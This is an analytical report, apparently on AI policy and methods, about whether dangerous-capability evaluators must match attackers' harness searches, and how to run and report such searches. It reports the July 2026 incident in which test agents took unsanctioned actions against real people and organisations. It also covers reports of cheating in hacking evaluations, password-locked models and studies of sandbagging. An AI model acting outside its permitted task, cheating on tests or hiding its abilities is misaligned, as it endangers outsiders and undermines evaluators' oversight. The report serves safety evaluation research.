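The evaluator cannot infer the safety claim from a low score without a reason to believe that the elicitation gap is too small to put the model over the danger threshold. Steps 1 to 4 show only that the evaluator needs some such reason. Step 5 makes the much stronger claim that only an equal search can provide it.

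Wei and colleagues defend something close to the first four steps for hacking, but they don't ask for an equal search. At minimum, they ask evaluators to raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. This takes few resources and is worth doing, but it isn't enough, because the CyberEvolver tests showed that revising the harness can still help after further attempts with the same agent have almost stopped helping.

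### Proof of danger needs no search

The argument applies only to reassuring results. A measured score is a lower bound, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also stresses, so a better harness can't overturn a finding of danger.

UK AISI's latest hacking test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful runs are enough to show, without a search, that the two Astra models can break into this network, although it had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.6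 Sol would have succeeded with a better harness. UK AISI notes that better harnesses, bigger budgets or human guidance could all improve performance.

Answering that question by search would be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, trying 60 harnesses five times each would cost about $50,000. Search is also hard when the model always fails, because every harness scores zero. The search would need to give partial credit or use a meta-agent that could learn from the traces of failed runs.

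### Can attackers really search?

Many attackers would run a bad search or none at all. SelfOp's search on known software flaws made GPT-5.4-mini slightly worse when it used the wrong batch size. Searching in advance also requires a set of practice tasks and a way to grade them, which take work to build.

In hacking, these obstacles are fairly low. Wei and colleagues point out that their methods could help less sophisticated attackers because they learn from feedback on the tasks, not from expert knowledge. Old software flaws and public competitions supply practice tasks, and attackers who search directly on the target don't need any. Most attackers won't have to search at all, since one capable person can publish a harness that thousands of others copy. The evaluator should therefore worry about the best search whose results will spread, which may be far better than any the typical attacker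 could run.

Attackers who depend on a commercial model also have to get past its provider. They can avoid this problem once open models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Outside hacking, the case for step 2 is weaker. In biology, for example, the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can write laboratory protocols. Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and scientists tried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. An attacker could imitate the grading models but would struggle to repeat the laboratory work, so a search would find protocols that score well but may not work.

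Extra compute also seems to help less where feedback is poor. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the gains were largest on tasks where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The experiment varied the budget for each run, not the harness, but a harness search also depends on feedback.

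### Would the best public harness do instead?

An evaluator could try to avoid the search by using the best harness already available. On TerminalBench-2, this would have worked very well.

But SelfOp also started from a strong public harness, OpenAI's Codex, and still made a large gain. The results probably differ because several teams had tuned their harnesses for TerminalBench-2, while nobody had tuned Codex, a general coding product, for triggering known software flaws. A public harness is a good substitute for search when people have already competed to improve it on similar tasks.

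### An equal budget doesn't give an equal result

Even if the evaluator runs the attacker's search with the attacker's budget, as step 5 requires, the result shows only what one search happened to find. Another search with the same budget might find a better configuration.

This gets worse as the number of attackers grows. Suppose n attackers and the evaluator each run one search, all with the same method and budget, so that only luck decides whose harness is best. Each of the n + 1 searchers is equally likely to come first. The chance that at least one attacker beats the evaluator is therefore

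n / (n + 1),

which is 50% for one attacker and 95% for 20. If the evaluator runs m searches and keeps the best harness, the chance falls to n / (n + m). Getting it down to 5% against 20 attackers would take 380 searches.

How much this matters depends on how widely the results vary. If the true success rates of the finished harnesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 will be about two points above the average, which will rarely change a safety verdict. With a standard deviation of five points, it will be about nine points above. An evaluator can estimate this spread by running a few searches, but not by running a single large one.

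Attackers can also spend more than any evaluator. They have months or years after a model's release, while a government institute has to move on to the next model. The difference in money alone may not be a serious problem, because larger budgets can bring small returns, as in the AGL-SKILL experiments. But nobody has published a comparable test for attackers who spend millions on security tasks.

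Future improvements in meta-agents are harder to account for, because an evaluator can't use next year's models today, however much it spends. Its claims can cover only current methods, which is why Redwood Research wants developers to repeat their tests.

### What evaluators have that attackers lack

Developers testing their own model get more search per dollar than an attacker does. They can test a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to comply with every request, so they don't lose runs to refusals. They can also start before release, and they can usually fine-tune the model. Redwood Research argues that a good red team stays ahead of a lone attacker even as public methods improve, because both can use each newly published technique.

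With these advantages, an evaluator might match a modest attacker for less money. They don't help much against a well-funded government, which could have skilled staff and unpublished methods. The advantages are also smaller for open models, because attackers have the same weights and can remove refusals themselves.

Outside evaluators can't count on having any of this. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold them back from British testers until a US review. In October the UK's AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* makes clear that this access rests on voluntary agreements.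 UK AISI had also said in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. An institute that gets a model on release day has no head start on attackers, and a legal duty to match them would achieve little without a right of access to the models.

### Abilities that a harness may not reach

An attacker can also retrain the model, which a harness search does not cover. Some of the evidence that this matters comes from experiments with models that hide an ability on purpose.

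In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit that ability without the password. Some models had only learned to answer badly when the password was missing. Others had also undergone circuit-breaking, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers and makes the ability harder to recover.

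Prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The researchers tested particular prompting techniques rather than an automated search, so a long search might still have found a prompt that worked. Even so, an evaluator who tried only prompts would have badly underestimated these models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

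An evaluator may not need much data to unlock a model's ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they all came from a narrow range of tasks. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

Ordinary models can also gain from retraining. As part of their $36 experiment, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 33 successful runs it had produced on the practice tasks. After five passes through this data, the model did better on the held-out tasks at every number of attempts they tried. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, which hurts an attacker who relies on many attempts.

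For an open model, a harness search alone can miss part of what attackers could do, because they can also fine-tune the model. Leaving out fine-tuning matters less for a closed model, unless the provider sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. A fully automatic search also leaves out the human attacker. UK AISI's Zero Energy test, for instance, didn't measure how much the models could help a person.

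The password experiments are less informative about models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by their own choice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. That study had only ten test models and one team of investigators, so it offers no numerical guarantees. Researchers still rely on the same kinds of artificial model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), for example, uses both password-locked and circuit-broken ones. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen models sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

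### A successful search creates something to guard

A successful search for the best hacking harness produces a better hacking agent. The harness may be only a few files of text and code, so it is much easier to copy than the model's weights. It may also work on other models, as GLM-5.1's playbook did.

If such a harness leaked, attackers with almost no budget would get a configuration they could never have found themselves, and the evaluator's search would have increased the danger it was meant to measure. Evaluators can reduce this risk by restricting access to the harness and publishing only its score. But the risk grows as more organisations have to run searches, and some of them will have weaker security than a government institute or a large developer.

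#### The July 2026 incident

Testing can also harm people directly. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking tests, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do for a real attacker.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, and the investigation found no real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

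UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of anything. Nobody had told them to act against outsiders or explicitly forbidden it. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had the instructions they needed.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. That rate is a poor guide to other tests because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Sealed environments appear much safer, though not perfectly safe. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet through a configuration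 mistake and gained access to real organisations.

An automated search would add to the hazard because it needs many more runs than an ordinary evaluation. If a harness succeeds because its agent goes outside the permitted task, a search that rewards only success will select that harness and build on it. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A search therefore needs rules that disqualify successes obtained this way, and monitoring that can stop a run.

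#### Realism against safety

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It could then resume most of its evaluations.

Each restriction makes the test a little less like a real attack. An attacker's agent can look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may score lower than the attacker's would. This difference adds to the elicitation gap, and harness search inside a sealed environment will not remove it. Evaluators can copy common tools and documents into the environment, but they can't safely include everything an attacker could reach.

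The Australian government guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends containment for tests in which evaluators have weakened a model's safeguards to see its full abilities. It advises evaluators to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse emergency shutdowns, and it warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Unlike attackers, evaluators have to protect bystanders, and a rule that they must reproduce the attacker's conditions exactly would conflict with this advice.

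### What could replace some of the search?

#### Safety margins

The easiest substitute for running the attacker's search is a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts imprecise elicitation as long as a margin covers the error. It is hard to know how large the margin should be.

Past searches give some idea of how large a safety margin an evaluator would need. SelfOp raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 67.5%, which removed about 36% of its failures. If a search removed the same share from a model that scores 40%, its score would rise to about 62%. With a threshold at 50%, a ten-point margin would therefore be far too small. To allow for such a gain, the evaluator would have to treat every model scoring above about 22% as dangerous. That would be safe, but it could keep many harmless models off the market.

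Safety margins work better after evaluators have removed the limits on performance that they can easily remove, such as a small token budget. *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. No ordinary margin would cover a sevenfold difference, and buying more tokens is much simpler than searching for a harness.

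Someone still has to run searches to find out how large the gaps usually are. But a few careful searches on representative tasks could help set the margins for many models, at least until search methods improve.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It can also teach a model some of what a harness would otherwise supply, such as a good order for the steps of a task. To use it, the evaluator must be able to change the model's weights and must have either demonstrations or a reliable way to grade attempts.

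Training a model on human demonstrations can limit its performance. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training such an agent to imitate people could make it worse. Fine-tuning also can't provide a missing tool or extend a step limit, so it works best combined with a good harness. *The Elicitation Game* likewise found that combining techniques improved elicitation. Fine-tuning also leaves the evaluator with dangerous weights to guard.

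#### Elicitation contests

Evaluators can also pay other people to search. Petrov and Volkov tested this by opening AI tracks at two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000. Competitors built their own agents, and the best AI teams finished in the top 5% and top 10%. The bounties totaled only $7,500. The results also indicated that agents could reliably solve challenges that take a typical human competitor up to an hour.

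A contest addresses the problem of many attackers more directly than one large search does. Each team brings different ideas, so the organisers see the best of many attempts, as the world would after a release. The prize money understates the resources used, though, because competitors contribute their own time and often their own computing.

The main limitation of open contests is secrecy. Organisers can't give a helpful-only model or a set of dangerous tasks to anyone who signs up, and competitors may publish or keep what they build. Open contests therefore suit released models and harmless practice tasks. For more sensitive work, an evaluator could invite a small group of vetted teams, but would get fewer ideas. UK AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent harnesses in November 2024.

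#### Testing again after release

However large its budget, an evaluation can't account for later improvements in search methods. Evaluators can address this by retesting old models as methods improve, either in the best new harnesses or in one that a newer meta-agent designs for them.

It isn't obvious when to run a new evaluation. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked which advances should trigger one and how anyone could tell that those advances had occurred. Evaluating on a fixed schedule is simple but could miss a sudden improvement. Evaluating whenever public benchmark scores jump, such as when a new harness raises them by ten points, would be a faster response, but it could miss any improvements that attackers keep private.

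For a closed model, repeated testing is a reasonable substitute for a large pre-release search, because the developer can still respond to a bad result after release. It works poorly as a substitute when the model is open, because the developer can use later results to warn defenders but can't take back the weights.

### The same method, the same budget or an equally good bound

"Evaluators must match the attacker's search" could mean three different duties.

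A duty to use the same search method as an attacker would be hard to follow because evaluators don't know which method an attacker will choose. That choice made a large difference on CVE-Bench. If a regulator prescribed one method, evaluators would have to keep using it even after attackers had switched to another.

Spending the same budget as an attacker is easier to check, and some companies have promised something like it. In one framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the company lists prompt optimization among its elicitation techniques and promises to extrapolate from the resources it uses to those that relevant attackers have. They scored the framework 75% on this point, but wanted to know what resources the company assumes attackers have. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

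Even when evaluators have a figure for an attacker's search budget, matching it can be the wrong choice. They need less if the model has already crossed the threshold, or if a helpful-only version makes each test more productive. If hundreds of attackers will each run a search and share the best result, evaluators need more. Requiring equal budgets also gives evaluators an incentive to spend money on a poor search, since the rule would measure spending and not what they learned.

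The remaining option is to require evaluators to support the safety claim as well as an equal search would. Open Philanthropy describes a similar aim of establishing reliable upper bounds on agents' performance within the available budget. The evaluator would name the attackers and budgets that the claim covers, then give evidence that those attackers could not beat the evaluator's result by enough to reach the threshold. That evidence could come from a search, a well-tuned public harness, fine-tuning, a contest or the gains from searches on similar tasks. Neither such evidence nor an equal search gives a mathematical guarantee.

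This duty is the most defensible of the three but also the easiest to abuse, because a company could present a weak argument and call it a bound. Whoever makes the safety claim should therefore have to show why the gap is small. If they can't, they should either run the search or treat the model as dangerous.

An evaluator would need to run a search in some cases but not others. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 2% in a harness that many teams have tuned for similar tasks, a search is probably unnecessary. If an open model scores 40% on hacking tasks that are cheap to run, the evaluator needs to try both a search and fine-tuning, because attackers can do both and nobody can recall the weights. If a model scores 40% on tasks where each run is expensive or could endanger outsiders, it may be wiser to assume that an attacker could reach the threshold than to run hundreds of tests to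 find out.

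## How should a budgeted search be run and reported?

An evaluator's search can overstate or understate a model's capability. Choosing the best configuration from a few noisy tests overstates it, while stopping too early or using a weak search method understates it. Understating capability is worse for a safety claim, but overstating it can contribute to that error, because an evaluator who mistakes luck for progress will believe the elicitation worked when it found nothing.

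### Setting up the search

The evaluator should make most of the decisions before seeing any results.

1. Name the attacker, the number of targets and the total budget. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker no outside help, since help would blur how much of the danger came from the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, switched off the part of a search program that fetches harnesses already tuned for the benchmark. Both choices make sense for a scientific comparison, but a real attacker would take the help, so a safety evaluator should allow it.
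2. Split the budget between search and use. An attacker with B dollars, N targets and k attempts at each, at a run cost of c, has B − N·k·c left for the search. With $10,000, a thousand targets and one $2 attempt at each, that is $8,000. With four attempts at each, it is only $2,000. The evaluator can test both splits.
3. Fix what the search may change and which model designs the harness. The designer should be the strongest model the attacker could use, and it should see the full record of each run. Yang and colleagues at first converted these records into tidier text, and found that this sometimes removed details the designer needed.
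4. Divide the tasks into feedback tasks, selection tasks and held-out tasks. Yang and colleagues used 20%, 20% and 60%.
5. Run several independent searches. Yang and colleagues found this more useful than spending the same money on one long search, because separate searches explore more varied designs.
6. Freeze the winner and score it once on the held-out tasks, alongside the original harness. If anyone then changes the harness in response to the result, those tasks have become part of the search set and the evaluator needs new ones.

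Some benchmarks are too small to split into search and test sets, which is why Meta-Harness searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. *ModularRSI* (2026) avoids the problem by collecting 120 practice tasks from other sources and keeping the whole benchmark for the final test. Its search raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 52.4%, a gain of about four tasks.

The held-out tasks should also resemble the attacker's real targets. If those targets will be unfamiliar, a random split of one benchmark is too easy a test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore adds five benchmarks that the first stage of its search did not use.

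Running several searches also lets the evaluator report a better quantity. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should estimate the expected score on new tasks when someone searches with a given budget and uses whatever the search returns. This is V(M, B) from the first section. Each search is one run of that procedure, so the average held-out score of the winners estimates V, and the spread of their scores indicates how much a luckier attacker might gain.

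With three $20 searches, the average held-out score of the three winners estimates V(M, $20). An attacker with $60 could run all three and keep the winner with the best selection score, so that winner's held-out score estimates what $60 buys. Picking the winner by its held-out score would inflate the estimate. If three harnesses were equally good and each was tested on its own tasks, the best score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

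### How much luck adds to the winning score

Suppose a search produces 40 candidates and tests each on 50 tasks. Every candidate truly succeeds 50% of the time, so the search has achieved nothing. A score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 percentage points.

The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate should therefore score about 50 + 2.16 × 7.1 = 65%, an apparent gain of 15 points.

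The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives multipliers of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The table shows the expected best score when every candidate's true score is 50%.

| Candidates | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 54% |
| 16 | 63% | 56% |
| 40 | 65% | 58% |

These figures assume that each candidate's luck is independent. Usually all the candidates are tested on the same tasks, so if those happen to be easy, every score rises together. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) points out that this shared luck cancels out when scores are compared to pick the winner. If half the variance is shared, the best of the 40 should score about 61% instead of 65%.

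Hu and Tang measured the effect in real searches. In each of 20 rounds, small Qwen models proposed four new versions of their own instructions and kept the best if it beat the current one. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries by topic, and solving GSM8K maths problems. With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its score on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 selection tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

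GEPA had the same problem. With 16 selection tasks, its own scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on the bank queries, and the held-out gain was 1.2. (The published GEPA results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine them.)

A small selection set doesn't always make the search itself worse, because testing each candidate on fewer tasks lets the search try more candidates within the same budget. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 selection tasks than with 16. In the simpler loop, more selection tasks helped with sorting questions, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 14 to 24 points, but made no clear difference in maths.

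Stricter rules for accepting a revision didn't help either. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement on 16 tasks, the two models they tested on question sorting lost 7 and 12 points of real gain. An evaluator can therefore let the search accept uncertain improvements on a small selection set, as long as the reported score comes from separate tasks.

#### What a held-out set corrects

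In the example with 40 equal candidates, scoring the winner on 50 new tasks removes the 15-point bias, so its expected score is again 50%. But the new score has a standard error of 7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. With 200 new tasks, the interval extends 7 points either way, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 385 tasks.

The number of held-out tasks can decide a safety verdict. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and the winning harness scores 40% on the held-out tasks. With 200 tasks, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 46%, below the threshold. With 50 tasks it is about 51%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the harness already exceeds the threshold.

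Small held-out sets can also miss real gains. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of TerminalBench-2, used 10 more to choose the best configuration, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain across three models was zero. This is good evidence against a large improvement, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points, and the search ran for only five rounds.

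Even a modest check is worth the extra runs. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 new tasks, which took a tenth as many runs as a search with 16 selection tasks. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

When tasks are scarce, an evaluator can split them at random many times, choose a candidate on one part, score it on the other, and average the results. Zhang and colleagues developed a version that weights every shortlisted candidate instead of choosing one. With their settings, a candidate that scores 40% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. An attacker would use the best candidate, so a safety evaluator should select only the top scorer in each split. This makes the error bars less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations,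 intervals covered the true value as little as 90% of the time when only the top scorer was selected, compared with 94% to 96% for the weighted version.

### When to stop

Wei and colleagues' advice to continue until the score stops rising needs a graph of the best score against the budget. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, introduced a way to draw one from a single set of independent tries. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The expected best of n tries is then

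Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ],

where the bracket is the chance that the i-th score is the highest of n random draws from the list.

Take ten invented harness designs that score 40, 42, 44, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 and 60.

| Designs tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 55.2 |
| 10 | 57.6 |

The curve flattens, as it would for any list of scores, because the formula can't give more than the highest score on the list, which is 60 here, however large n gets. An eleventh design might score 75. Card and colleagues warn that the curve will appear to level off, and they make no claim about budgets larger than the one spent.

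Such curves are also noisy. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two kinds of text classifier using 25 tries of each. One sample suggested that the second kind would eventually overtake the first, and another suggested that it never would. The paper provides a method for drawing confidence bands around the curves.

Both methods assume that the tries are independent, which isn't true when each harness builds on the last. For that kind of search, the evaluator can save the leading harness at several points, say after $5, $10, $20 and $40, and score the saved versions on the held-out tasks once the search is over. The report should show every score, since reporting only the highest would reintroduce the selection error. Repeating the whole search a few times shows how much these scores vary between runs.

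#### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve shows that one search method, with one designing model and one set of permitted changes, has stopped finding improvements. A different method may still find some. In Zhang and colleagues' HarnessCompass experiments, the older method levelled off, but their method did better with the same starting harness and model. An evaluator who took the first plateau as the limit would have underestimated performance on held-out tasks by almost six points.

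Good designs may also be rare. If one design in 50 would take a model over the threshold, the probability that none of 40 independent designs will do so is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Reducing that to 5% takes 149 designs.

The safest rule is to fix the budget in advance at the attacker's level and spend all of it. Yang and colleagues chose $20 because pilot searches had levelled off by that point. That is reasonable for an engineering study, but a claim about attackers with $1,000 needs a longer search. An evaluator can stop early after finding that the model is over the threshold, provided the result holds on a fresh set of tasks. Checking the same held-out set after every round and stopping at the first high score would produce false alarms.

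#### How far to extrapolate

An evaluator who can't afford the attacker's budget can extrapolate from smaller searches. Suppose several searches average 38% on held-out tasks at $5, 43% at $10, 46% at $20 and 47% at $40, and the threshold is 60%. A cautious evaluator might assume that each further doubling adds no more than the largest gain so far, 5 points. The projected score is then 57% at $160 and 62% at $320. Ignoring error in the scores, this supports a claim that attackers with $160 would stay below the threshold, but not those with $320. Even the $160 projection relies on an assumption that nobody has tested for harness search, and a much larger budget might pay for a different kind of search.

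The success rate is more predictable for repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the success rate after k attempts often follows exp(−a·k^(−b)), with a and b positive. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on one attempt and b is 0.5, the formula gives 63% for four attempts and 80% for 16. The formula approaches 100% as k grows, so it will overestimate success at large k if some tasks are beyond the model. It also doesn't cover an attacker who revises the harness between attempts.

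### Counting attempts in on-target search

On-target search needs no held-out tasks. However, the evaluator needs to count every attempt, including those used only to revise the harness, and compare the result with that of the same number of plain attempts, as in the 16-attempt CyberEvolver tests.

The usual pass@k formula treats any k of the recorded runs as interchangeable, so it doesn't work when each prompt depends on the previous failures. Wei and colleagues therefore directly measured the share of tasks solved by the k-th attempt. To measure how much that share varies, an evaluator has to restart the whole sequence several times.

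Wang and colleagues compared several ways to use five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the agent learning from the task's own tests whether it had succeeded. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 67.6 |
| Five plain attempts | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each with a summary of the last one | 87.1 |
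| Five attempts, revising the harness for each task | 85.6 |
| Five attempts, revising one harness shared by all tasks | 79.0 |

The agent scored 18 points higher when the harness was revised for each task than it did with a single attempt, but simply repeating the attempt accounts for 14 of those points. Giving the agent a summary of its last attempt worked slightly better than revising the harness.

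The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Its scores measure an agent's efficiency relative to human players. Within 2,000 actions per game, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games reward adaptation and give detailed feedback, while Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line.

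An evaluator can't easily tell in advance which pattern a set of dangerous tasks will follow, so it is safer to run both kinds of retry and base the safety claim on the higher score. The two can differ in cost even with the same number of attempts, because revising a harness takes extra model calls, so the evaluator should also compare total spending.

### When the model never succeeds

If a model fails all n independent attempts, its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. After fifty failures, the rate could still be almost 6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 trials. At a 1% rate, an attacker with a thousand similar targets would still succeed about ten times.

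This calculation covers only the harness the evaluator tested. Kaur makes a more general argument that is useful for searches, which is that a negative result is informative only if the procedure would probably have succeeded on a dangerous model and probably have failed on a safe one. If those chances of success are 90% and 10%, one failed search divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, the odds fall by only a third.

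An evaluator can estimate the first of these chances with a positive control, by running the same search on a model known to have an ability that its starting harness doesn't reveal, such as one of the password-locked models from the previous section. If the search can't recover that ability, its failure on the model being evaluated is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability in question. Recovering the hidden ability is only partly reassuring, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than a natural one.

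### What the report should state

Readers need to know what the search could have missed before they can judge a claim that a model lacks a capability. The report should give:

- the attacker and budget the claim covers, the number of targets, the attempts allowed at each, and the danger threshold;
- the starting harness, the changes the search could make, the designing model, and any access to the internet or to fine-tuning;
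- everything the budget paid for. In *RSIGym* (2026), where agents improve other agents, budgets of $500 and $1,000 cover running and training the target model, but the agent doing the research costs extra;
- the number of searches and candidates, including abandoned ones, since the selection error depends on them;
- the size and source of each set of tasks, and whether any person or agent saw the held-out ones. *RSIGym* openly labels its scores as not held-out, because its agents had seen the tasks;
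- search-set and held-out scores for both the original harness and the winner, with margins of error;
- the treatment of crashed runs, refusals and successes achieved by cheating;
- held-out scores at several budgets, and the reason the search ended;
- for on-target search, the total attempts and the result of the same number of plain ones;
- the result of any positive control.

Published research often leaves out some of this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined several well-known methods and rated most as only partly matching budgets in their comparisons. For GEPA, it notes that equal numbers of runs don't mean equal compute. It also found that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, had no strict held-out set because its full scores include tasks used in the search.

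### What a modest search would cost

Suppose each search produces 40 candidates. A quick test on 10 tasks eliminates 30 of them, and the other 10 run on 40 more tasks. That takes 40 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 800 runs, so three searches take 2,400. Scoring the three winners and the original harness on 200 held-out tasks takes another 800, for a total of 3,200 runs.

| Run cost | Where the figure comes from | Total |
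|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | SelfOp's tests on known software flaws | $4,000 |
| $10 | UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit | $32,000 |
| $168 | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network | $538,000 |

The designing model, staff time and the work of building tasks would add to these totals. Building enough tasks may be the hardest part, since few sets of dangerous tasks are large enough to reserve 200 for a final test.

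The final test accounts for a quarter of the runs. Cutting it from 200 tasks to 50 would reduce the total number of runs by only 19% but double the margin of error on the score used to reach the verdict.
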